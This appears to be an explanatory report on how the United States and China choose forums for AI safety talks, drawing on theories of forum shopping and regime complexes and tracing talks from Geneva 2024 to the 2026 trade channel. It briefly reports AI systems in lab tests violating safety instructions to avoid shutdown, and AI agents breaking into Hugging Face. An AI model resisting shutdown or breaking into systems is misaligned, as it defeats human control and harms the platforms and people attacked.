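# Which international forums host AI safety cooperation between rival states

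## Rival states, advanced AI risks and the kinds of forum they can use

An international forum on AI safety is a standing or recurring setting in which governments, or experts from their countries, negotiate or exchange information about the dangers of advanced AI. Rival states can choose from many settings. Their diplomats meet at the United Nations, their officers in military talks, and their researchers on scientific panels. Their leaders also meet directly. Before two rivals can talk about AI, they have to settle which forum to use and which ministry on each side will handle the issue.

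In September 2026, the United States and China held their first official AI talks of Donald Trump's second term in New York. The talks were part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side, as Global Times' *China, US hold economic and trade talks in New York* reported. Bessent's main proposal on AI was that the two governments notify each other of national security incidents, he told reporters in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Trade talks led by a finance minister are an odd place to set up such a warning system, since the proposal had little to do with commerce. In May 2024, under President Biden, officials from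 the two countries had met in Geneva for a dialogue on AI alone. Whether the trade talks were a sensible forum depends on what rivals want from each other and what each kind of forum can give them.

### Why two states dominate

Rival states compete for military or technological advantage and do not trust each other's assurances. The rivalry that matters most for advanced AI is between the United States and China, because companies there develop almost all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which forty experts wrote in a personal capacity, finds that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is elsewhere. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions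 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States therefore leads China by five to one in computing power but by less than two to one in notable models, and neither government could make frontier AI safe by regulating only its own companies.

The shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, dates them to May 2025. The same study found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, so by November 2026 the count was two doublings old. It also misses any cluster that its owner has not disclosed. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the order of the two countries, which is hardly in doubt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

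Other states control parts of the chip supply chain. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and each has at least 80% of its market. But most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the experts to assess a frontier model. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would cover most frontier training. It would be much less effective against misuse, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published), and the developer can then do almost nothing to stop a malicious user.

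### Shared risks and dividing interests

Rival states cooperate on dangerous technology when it suits both. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives several reasons. Some dangers cross borders or shrink only if both sides act. Rivals also want to avoid a conflict that starts from a misreading, and some projects, such as fusion research, cost more than one state wants to pay. At least four risks from advanced AI give Washington and Beijing such reasons to cooperate.

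One risk that rival states share is the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Criminals already use AI systems in cyberattacks, and the United Nations panel found that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to develop a biological weapon, though by how much is poorly understood. A group that released a pathogen would threaten both the United States and China. The two countries' agreements to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency are a modest precedent for cooperating against such groups.

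An AI agent, a system that plans and uses software tools to pursue a goal, could malfunction in one country and damage networks in another, and the victim might not be able to tell the accident from an attack. The panel also warns that agents may coordinate badly, fight or collude when they interact.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In laboratory settings, some systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, though this is weaker evidence than a real-world accident would be. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said at its launch that science cannot currently guarantee against catastrophic harm as AI capabilities grow (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). The US and Chinese governments at least talk as if they share this worry. In November 2026, Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment in command of the technology (The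 Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

The last of the four risks is AI in nuclear command, the chain of people and machines through which a leader learns of an attack and orders a launch. Neither state gains from a launch caused by a software error, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

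The United States and China still compete over AI. American officials and companies accuse Chinese firms of distillation, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The Chinese government calls the accusation groundless. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of two Chinese ministries.

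Work on AI safety can itself intensify the rivalry. Bucknall and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, makes models safer and also improves their performance. Tests of whether a model can help to build a chemical or nuclear weapon involve national security secrets, and a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built software. The leading state has the most to lose if its rival learns more from the exchange. Even so, leading states sometimes share safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and an AI safety technique would have to meet the same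 condition.

### Three problems that a forum may have to solve

Sometimes two governments want the same outcome and only lack information. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory began to attack American hospital networks, Washington would want to know within hours whether Beijing had ordered it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September 2026 on an incident channel, which would serve in such a case. The channel needs someone to answer on each side and a shared understanding of what to report. Its main weakness is that governments may not be candid, because sending a warning means admitting that something has gone wrong at home.

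Agreeing on a common rule is a different task. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and once the custom exists, nobody gains by switching alone. Some AI standards work the same way. If both governments tested models before release, a single test protocol would help each understand the other's results, but each would prefer the protocol its own laboratories already use. They would bargain hard over which protocol to adopt, then have little reason to break the agreement. No such protocol exists so far, and the United Nations panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions.

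Restraint is harder because each side is tempted to continue the conduct it wants the other to stop. Suppose two rival governments can each slow the training of increasingly capable models or continue it. Each would most like to continue while the other slows. Its second choice is for both to slow, its third is for both to continue, and its last is to slow alone. In a single round, each government does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue even though both would prefer that both slowed. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

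Restraint can survive if the rounds repeat and each side answers a violation by racing from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's, and let k be the number of months for which it can cheat before the rival responds. Cheating does not pay as long as

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. A government with δ = 0.9 keeps its promise if the rival responds after six months (0.9^6 is about 0.53) and breaks it if cheating stays hidden for seven (0.9^7 is about 0.48). The payoffs are invented, but in general a promise is less reliable the longer a side can cheat unseen. A forum for restraint therefore needs inspection or another means of verification. AI can also change a lot in half a year. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that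 leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

Neither government has shown much interest in restraint of this kind. China's foreign ministry dismissed calls by American technology leaders to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Much depends on what the two governments believe about the danger. If both came to think that a race would end in loss of control whoever won it, T would fall below R and the temptation to race would disappear. They would then mainly need to convince each other that they held this belief, which is again a problem of information.

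### Five kinds of forum

Forums differ in their members, their way of deciding, their secrecy and the concessions on offer. Individual bodies depart from the usual pattern.

| Kind of forum | Who sits in it | How it decides | How secret it is | What each side can offer there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-control and military | Defence and foreign ministries, officers, weapons experts | Agreement of all parties; a treaty usually needs ratification at home | High during talks; treaty texts are usually public | Limits on weapons, notifications, hotlines, inspections |
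| Trade | Trade, finance and commerce ministries | Exchange of concessions between delegations | Closed sessions, public summaries | Tariff cuts, purchases, market access; export controls if the agenda includes them |
| Scientific | Researchers and technical agencies | Broad agreement on findings, with no power to bind states | Low for published work, high for dangerous tests | Evidence, test methods, data, expert time |
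| Universal or summit | All UN members, or an invited group of states, often with companies present | Often consensus on a text; some bodies vote | Public speeches, private drafting | Endorsement of principles, money and training for poorer states |
| Leader-to-leader | Two heads of state or government and a few advisers | Direct agreement, with details left to officials | High in the room; each side publishes its own account | Instructions to a whole government, bargains across ministries |

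Much of the difference comes from the negotiators' powers. Trade negotiators can negotiate tariffs, and the American and Chinese teams were working on lower duties for US$30 billion of goods from each side. But Greer said that US export controls were not on the agenda when the teams discussed AI. Military negotiators can discuss nuclear command while keeping secrets. They face an unfamiliar difficulty with AI because private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and officers cannot offer to limit models their ministries do not own.

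Leaders can override these divisions, but they have little time. The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour, and Trump's opening remarks alone covered the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme and farm exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The promise of greater cooperation on AI appeared in the Chinese account of the meeting when Washington had not yet published its own, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted. Officials on both sides have to guess at much of what an agreement in this form means.

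A universal forum lets every state take part, including those that neither build frontier models nor can inspect them, and these states often have different priorities. The UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, was open to all 193 member states. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, before the dialogue, governments were the only group of participants to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part in the dialogue at working level. Universal forums usually produce texts in which states endorse a goal and then pursue it separately. Bucknall and colleagues call this "coordination" and reserve "collaboration" for joint work, such as two governments testing a model together.

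### Tracks, mandates and the consensus rule

Diplomats also sort talks by the official status of the participants. In Track 1, officials talk to officials and can commit their governments. Track 2 brings together only private experts, who can speak more freely because they cannot commit anyone. Track 1.5 mixes the two, with officials often attending in a private capacity. Many unofficial meetings apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

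Unofficial contact between the United States and China is much more extensive than official contact. Their researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has supplied more foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers than any other country, although most of those papers have no foreign author. Official talks, known as Track 1, are particularly weak on AI because government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The people who can decide policy may therefore be unable to check a model, while those who can check it have no authority to decide. This is called the expertise–authority gap, and moving talks from one track to another tends to add expertise but lose authority, or the reverse.

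An official forum normally has a mandate, the written statement of what it may discuss and decide. The General Assembly resolution that created the United Nations panel limits it to the non-military domain, so the panel can assess loss of control and criminal misuse but not AI in nuclear command. A mandate can also set a time limit. The panel has three years, whereas the accompanying dialogue among governments is authorised to meet only once more, as participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out. A rival state may accept a forum because its narrow mandate excludes subjects such as weapons or export controls.

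The consensus rule lets any single member block an outcome. Rivals like it because nobody can outvote them, but it leads to weak texts and long delays. The rule changes nothing in talks between two states, since both must agree anyway, but its effect grows with membership. If every state had an independent 99% chance of accepting a draft, two states would both accept it 98% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only about 14% of the time. Real governments follow allies and trade favours, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small chances of refusal add up. Scientists use "consensus" more loosely. The UN panel's report rests on "broad consensus", which does not require any member to endorse every point, so a lone American or Chinese dissenter could not have stopped its publication.

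## How states choose a forum

Governments can usually take the same AI question to several forums. A duty to report serious AI accidents could come up in military talks, in a trade consultation or at the United Nations, and negotiators in each would probably write a different rule. Political scientists have studied such choices for more than two decades, mostly in trade, patents and the environment. They agree that a state picks a forum based on the result it expects there, but disagree about how far ahead the state looks and what happens when several forums make rules on the same subject.

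### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means taking an issue to the forum most likely to give the outcome a state prefers. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied governments that could file a trade complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), file it under a regional agreement, or not file at all. Busch argues that a government considers both how harsh the ruling against the defendant would be and what precedent it would set. For example, a country might challenge its neighbour's subsidy while paying a similar one to its own farmers. A victory at the WTO would help it sue other members later, but would also help them sue it, whereas a regional victory would affect only a few partners. If the precedent would hurt the country in either forum, it may prefer not to file.

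Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a government will care who could later invoke its promises. If the United States promised China in bilateral talks to report accidents at American laboratories, no third country could claim the same treatment, whereas every member could if the promise were made at the United Nations. States with many frontier laboratories therefore have a reason to prefer small forums, and states with none have a reason to prefer universal ones. The prediction is weaker for AI than for trade, because no court rules on AI disputes and a promise sets a precedent only in that other governments can quote it.

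*Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis, 2009) describes lobby groups and governments on both sides of a trade negotiation trying to choose forums whose rules favour them. It also finds that the hardest disputes tend to end up at the WTO, because its rules restrict members' use of coercion outside the organisation, while governments settle easier disputes between themselves. AI has no comparable body. The United States can restrict chip sales to China without going to an AI forum first, and nothing pushes the hardest AI disputes towards a universal institution.

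### Regime complexes

Many subjects have several international forums with no agreed ranking among them. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) named this arrangement a regime complex. The paper examines the ownership of seeds, plant genes and plant extracts. For most of history, anyone could take a sample and use it. Once biotechnology made this material valuable, seed and drug companies wanted patents on improved plants, and developing countries wanted control over wild ones. Five international institutions dealt with parts of the dispute, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the WTO and the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty. Different officials negotiated in each, on different timetables.

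Raustiala and Victor expected existing rules to constrain new ones and governments to shop among the forums. They also expected contradictions to appear where the rules of two institutions meet, and governments to resolve many of these in practice before renegotiating. The plant case fits all these expectations. After the biodiversity treaty recognised states' ownership of wild plants in 1992, the international gene banks could no longer give samples freely to everyone. They tried to separate the seeds collected before 1992 from those collected later, which was expensive and close to impossible because a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains. In 2002 governments wrote a new FAO treaty, which put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool.

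Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose American and Chinese officials agree that an "incident" means an attack on a computer network, while an international standards body defines it as any dangerous behaviour by a model. No authority could rule on which definition prevails. The theory predicts vague wording at first, then improvisation by the officials who run the incident channel, and a formal correction years later. It also predicts more contradictions in texts finished under a firm deadline, as happened with the WTO's patent rules and the biodiversity treaty, and a summit between leaders sets that kind of deadline.

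States sometimes deliberately write language into one agreement that conflicts with another, so that later negotiations have to deal with the conflict. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency. The biodiversity treaty, for example, seems to place patents below environmental and development goals, although rich countries were seeking stronger patent rules in the trade talks of the same years. Countries without frontier laboratories could try this with a UN text on fair access to AI, which they could then cite against export controls.

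### Regime shifting and contested multilateralism

*Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) uses the term "regime shifting" for a state's use of one forum to change or weaken rules that belong to another. American companies began to push for stronger patent protection abroad in the late 1970s. The natural forum was the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), but each country had one vote there, and developing countries wanted weaker standards for themselves. The United States and its allies therefore took the issue to the Uruguay Round of global trade negotiations, which produced the WTO and, in 1994, its agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS. Developing countries later used the same tactic, taking their objections to TRIPS to forums on biodiversity, public health and human rights.

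Morse and Keohane (2014) classify regime shifting as a form of contested multilateralism, in which a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity from an established institution to another whose rules conflict with those of the first. They call the move regime shifting if the second institution already exists and competitive regime creation if the coalition builds it.

In their account, this can happen only if the coalition has an outside option, meaning another forum it could use or build. Without one, it has to live with the status quo. If it has one, the other members would normally reform the old institution to keep the coalition inside. But if they don't believe its threat to leave, or a member with a veto blocks the reform, the coalition may leave.

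An early AI case follows part of this path. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, and the United States vetoed it at the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The negotiations then moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger group of mostly rich states, according to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. The case had a veto player and an outside option, but the G7 had no rules on the subject for an OECD panel to contradict, so it was forum shopping and not contested multilateralism in the full sense. The World AI Cooperation Organization, a new forum that China promotes, would also count as contested multilateralism only if its rules conflicted with those of an existing body.

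How long such a split lasts depends on the complaint. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, separate objections to a single policy from objections to an institution's whole political order. A government that dislikes one testing standard may come back when the standard changes, but one that rejects equal votes for all states has little reason to. Splits can also do some good. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that a rival forum reduces the gains from cooperation at first, but because it requires sacrifice, it also shows that the dissatisfied states are serious, and the others may then accommodate them.

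Morse and Keohane use "multilateral" for cooperation among three or more states, so talks between only the United States and China fall outside their theory. Their reasoning about outside options still applies, because each government negotiates knowing that the other could take the issue of AI to its allies, the United Nations or a body of its own.

### Using, selecting, changing or creating

Creating a new institution takes a government more work than its other options. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal list four options: using the institution at hand, selecting another existing one, changing one, and creating one. Morse and Keohane summarise the book as saying that leaders have bounded rationality and cannot compare every possible design, and that an arrangement that works tolerably well can survive large changes around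 it.

The theory predicts that governments will add AI to talks they already hold, even if a specialised forum would suit the subject better, and that they will create a new forum only after easier options have disappointed them. The US–China AI dialogue of 2026 fits this prediction better than the separate Geneva meeting of 2024, which the two governments held without first raising AI in a round of trade talks.

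### What draws a state to a forum

Membership is the most visible of the seven forum features that recur in these accounts. The FAO was open to all states, and developing countries dominated it. In 1983 they used it to declare plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind, a principle they could not have passed in a club of rich states. For AI, the right membership depends on the danger, since a forum of two states could cover most frontier training but not misuse by criminals. Klein and Patrick (2024) argue in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* for choosing members issue by issue, and approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

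A forum's decision rule determines who can block an outcome, and sometimes the default matters more than the number of votes required. The UN Security Council keeps a list of people whose assets states must freeze because of suspected links to Al-Qaida. For years a committee could remove a name only by consensus, so one government could keep a person on the list. The Council reversed the default in 2011, after European courts had struck down the EU regulation that carried out the sanctions. From then on, the committee needed consensus to overrule an independent reviewer who recommended removal. Morse and Keohane count 26 removals and three refusals in the years after the reviewer's appointment in 2010. States that set up an AI incident channel will face a similar choice. They could share a warning with other countries unless every member objects, or keep it secret unless every member agrees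 to share it. Both rules require consensus, but the first would lead to much more disclosure.

A government can also influence which forum handles an issue by how it frames that issue. In the biodiversity talks, developing countries spoke of protecting wild plants and sharing the profits from them. In the trade talks, rich countries presented patents as a spur to innovation. Each framing made the forum where it was used seem the obvious place for the issue. Officials could likewise present a restriction on AI chips as a security measure, for defence officials to handle, or as a trade barrier, for commerce officials. They could describe an AI system's attack on a foreign hospital as a military incident, a crime or the result of a faulty product.

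Framing in turn affects which ministry gains control. The WTO and the biodiversity convention have broadly the same member states, yet their rules on plants diverged. Raustiala and Victor attribute this partly to the fact that environment ministries sent officials to the convention, while trade and finance ministries sent officials to the WTO. The environment officials debated how to redistribute wealth from patents, while trade officials of the same governments had barely begun to review the patent rules. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) also lists the specialisation of government agencies as a reason for forum shopping. In AI talks, a finance ministry would probably look first for a deal on investment or market access, and a defence ministry for a limit on weapons, even if both had orders to reduce the same risk.

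Researchers have studied secrecy much less. The nearest evidence in the plant case is that advocacy groups could take part in the biodiversity talks but had little access to the WTO. The open forum produced more talk of redistribution, though the difference in ministries could also explain that. Closed talks generally let a government float a concession without an immediate attack at home and discuss a weakness that criminals could exploit. But they also leave allies and legislators unsure what it gave away. For AI, whether secrecy helps depends on the subject. A list of a model's weak points needs to stay secret, but a promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons reassures more people if both sides publish it.

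Entering a forum takes money and staff, but it also imposes other burdens on states. A country had to accept a whole package of obligations to join the WTO, so developing countries could not easily add their own demands to the patent talks. They did add them to the biodiversity negotiations, which were easy to enter. A forum that is hard to enter can therefore attract a state that wants to keep opponents out. Between rivals, the largest burdens are often political or technical, such as seeming weak at home or showing the other side how a model works.

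Finally, a state compares any forum with what it can get without agreement. Developing countries resisted stronger patent rules at WIPO for years, but accepted them in TRIPS at the end of the Uruguay Round because they would otherwise have lost the benefits of the new tariff cuts. In AI talks, a government that expects to build better models alone next year can wait, unless it thinks the harm from an accident in the meantime would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

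### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not estimate what either government wants. Let p be the chance that talks in a forum produce an agreement. Let B be the net benefit of that agreement to a state, compared with having none, and let c be the cost of entering, which the state pays whether or not the talks succeed. The value of the forum to that state is then

V = p × B − c.

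Each state enters only if its V is above zero. Suppose the United States and China are considering three forums.

| Forum | p | B for the US | c for the US | Value to the US | B for China | c for China | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | −1 |
| Trade | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Science | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

An arms-control agreement would be worth the most to both states, at 10 each. But its chance of success is only 0.2, so the expected benefit is 2, less than the 3 China would lose by entering. That loss might represent facts about its forces that it would have to reveal. The scientific forum has the best chance of success, 0.8, but success there is worth only 2 to the United States. Its expected benefit is therefore 1.6, less than the 2 it would lose by entering, which might represent the knowledge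 that a leading state gives away. Only the trade forum has a positive net value for both states. Two governments can therefore end up in trade talks even if neither thinks trade officials are the best people to deal with AI.

Costs are sometimes easier to change than benefits. If the United States could cut its cost of scientific exchange from 2 to 1, the forum's value to it would rise from −0.4 to 0.6, and both states would enter. Any cost below 1.6 would have the same effect. American officials might lower the cost by limiting the exchange to test methods and leaving out how the models work. The two governments could then use both the scientific and trade forums, since each would have a positive value.

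The arms-control forum is harder to make viable. China would enter if its cost fell below 2 or if the chance of agreement rose above 0.3. A payment from the United States would not work, because covering China's loss of 1 would use up the entire American gain of 1.

The formula leaves out how forums affect one another. A quarrel over tariffs might harm a scientific exchange, and a successful exchange might raise p in arms control a few years later. States also enter forums for reasons unrelated to agreement. Cihon and colleagues note that governments sometimes move an issue to a weak forum to placate people at home. Such a government has a negative c, because attendance brings a benefit, and V can be positive even when p is zero. A delegation's presence is therefore poor evidence that its government expects a result.

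### One central institution or many overlapping ones

One way to stop states from shopping among forums would be to create a single institution for AI. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Klein and Patrick, the search for a single institution had faded within a year, and they expect a regime complex for AI instead. Cihon and colleagues had already used the history of other treaties to compare the two designs.

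A central institution would have more power over states and competing organisations. Cihon and colleagues point to the WTO, whose rules are so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of a clash. Scattered institutions can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the problem. A single AI body would also need only one staff of machine-learning experts, who are scarce. Small countries and advocacy groups would have fewer meetings to attend.

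Large institutions, however, take long to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round needed 91 months for a 38% cut among 125 parties. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later round also covered patents and much else, but a central AI body would have a broad agenda too. AI could change beyond recognition in that time. A central body that starts with a bad design may also be hard to replace, and companies that want to influence the rules have only one place to lobby. Cihon and colleagues reply that founders can reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad design by scheduling renegotiations or ending the mandate on a fixed date. They add that many small bodies may be no safer from lobbying, since powerful actors can afford to send people to all of them.

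States also face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, because strict rules deter members and a large membership tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The trade-off may be milder for frontier training, because a strict agreement would need few signatories besides the United States and China. But a strict central body would constrain those two states most, so each has a strong reason to stay out.

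Klein and Patrick argue for using several institutions. Studying AI, sharing its benefits and regulating its military use are different jobs, and a body that is good at one may be bad at another. Governments can choose different partners for each job, and they can begin with voluntary commitments while a treaty is out of reach. Klein and Patrick concede that this arrangement may leave gaps and duplicate work. It also gives dissatisfied states more room to shop for forums or build rival ones, which Klein and Patrick consider particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. They propose shared principles from the outset and wide participation on some issues, but both remedies require a degree of agreement that rivals may lack.

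Much therefore depends on whether scattered institutions learn to coordinate. Cihon and colleagues give the encouraging example of trade, where regional, bilateral and global agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but only after decades of forum shopping and inaction. They do not claim to know how AI governance will develop, and recommend monitoring whether its institutions contradict each other, cooperate and fill the gaps between them. They also warn that the real obstacle may be geopolitical. A central body cannot make two rivals want an agreement. In the worked example, it would combine all three forums, but China would still lose by discussing arms control there. Several forums are the better choice for the United States and China for now, because the two countries can start with the subjects on which both expect to gain, although they may never get to the others.

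### Competition inside governments

Most of these theories treat a state as a single actor that compares forums and picks the best. In practice, several ministries want to run the talks, and each has its own idea of which forum is best. Raustiala and Victor come closest to describing this, since they observe that foreign ministries no longer dominate diplomacy and that domestic agencies bring their own agendas. But their account deals mainly with what happens once officials arrive at the talks, and less with how one ministry gains responsibility for the talks over another.

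In the worked example, the United States valued the arms-control and trade forums equally, at 1. Suppose that the finance ministry would also gain influence worth 0.3 to itself by running the trade talks, and the defence ministry would gain as much by running the arms-control talks. The national interest doesn't favour either forum, so the choice may depend on which minister the president trusts more, or on who asked first. If the president chose the trade forum, an observer who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the country cared more about trade than about security.

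Research on overlapping institutions also neglects companies because, as Abbott and Faude observe, it still concentrates on formal bodies made up of states. In AI, private firms hold the models and much of the expertise, and they also choose among forums. Leading firms sat on the OECD's expert group on AI but, as far as Cihon and colleagues could tell, gave less priority to UN meetings. A ministry put in charge of the issue may therefore still depend on firms it does not control.

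In both Washington and Beijing, a ministry that loses the argument over which forum to use can undermine the talks. It may give the other side a different message through its own contacts, or decline to help. If a defence ministry refused to lend its experts on nuclear command to a delegation of trade officials, an agreement on that subject would become less likely.

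## How US–China AI talks came to sit in the trade channel

Between 2024 and 2026, the US–China AI talks moved from diplomats and White House security staff to the officials who negotiate tariffs. AI went from being the only subject of a meeting to one item on a trade agenda. The order of events explains much of this change.

### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent a delegation led by the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led China's delegation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither government put arms-control officials in charge, although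 the Chinese foreign ministry has an arms-control department. Beijing apparently saw the meeting mainly as a matter of relations with the United States.

Asia Society calls the American team generalist and badly short of technical expertise, whereas analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have described it as technical. They may disagree partly about what "technical" means. Both leaders of the team held technology posts, so they were specialists compared with officials in a foreign ministry's regional department. But they made policy, and the US government tests frontier models outside the NSC and the State Department.

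No second round followed. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes the next two years as a freeze. Asia Society argues that the channel did not survive the change of American president mainly because generalists staffed it and no institution with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models backed it. But President Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without holding another round, so the change of president cannot be the whole explanation. A new administration might also have dropped a dialogue run by engineers just as readily. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on human control over nuclear weapons, which suggests that the two leaders could reach an AI agreement without the Geneva channel.

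### From Beijing to New York

By early 2026, Chinese experts were calling for new talks. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference a month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Washington published no matching statement at the time, so the American account of the talks came largely from Treasury Secretary Bessent. He listed "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, and said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, the Chinese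 ambassador, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda when he said the two sides should "check brakes before setting off". Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

The trade negotiators had more reasons to keep meeting. In Beijing the presidents had also agreed to create a Board of Trade, a joint body to decide which goods should get lower tariffs. A truce in the previous year's trade war was due to expire on 10 November, and both governments wanted to extend it. The AI dialogue had no staff or meeting schedule of its own, whereas the trade teams were preparing their eighth round.

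That round took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to AI, after its account of the economic agenda. Four days after the talks, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported. The foreign ministry had already described Geneva as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so the commerce ministry was counting only talks held under the trade mechanism. It also promised further communication with Washington through that mechanism.

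Chinese officials kept using the foreign ministry's older, diplomatic label for the dialogue while trade officials ran it. On 29 September, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing was willing to continue exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Bessent announced the main result before the presidents had met. On 21 September, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that he had told CNBC the two governments had agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. The talks were also meant to produce a common view of major risks such as runaway agents, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), from the American edition of the Hong Kong newspaper 星島日報.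 In May, Bessent had stressed non-state actors. The agenda probably widened partly because, over the summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Two texts about one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of 25 September. China's foreign ministry issued a one-page text on 26 September, and a ministry spokesperson answered questions about the name of the technology the same day. On AI, the two accounts compare as follows.

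| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

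The US and Chinese texts make almost identical commitments and differ mainly in what they call the technology. Trump told reporters that "artificial" means fake, and wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese spokesperson's reply that Beijing "attaches importance to the US side's position" and respects its wording. The spokesperson did not adopt the term, and China's text kept "AI".

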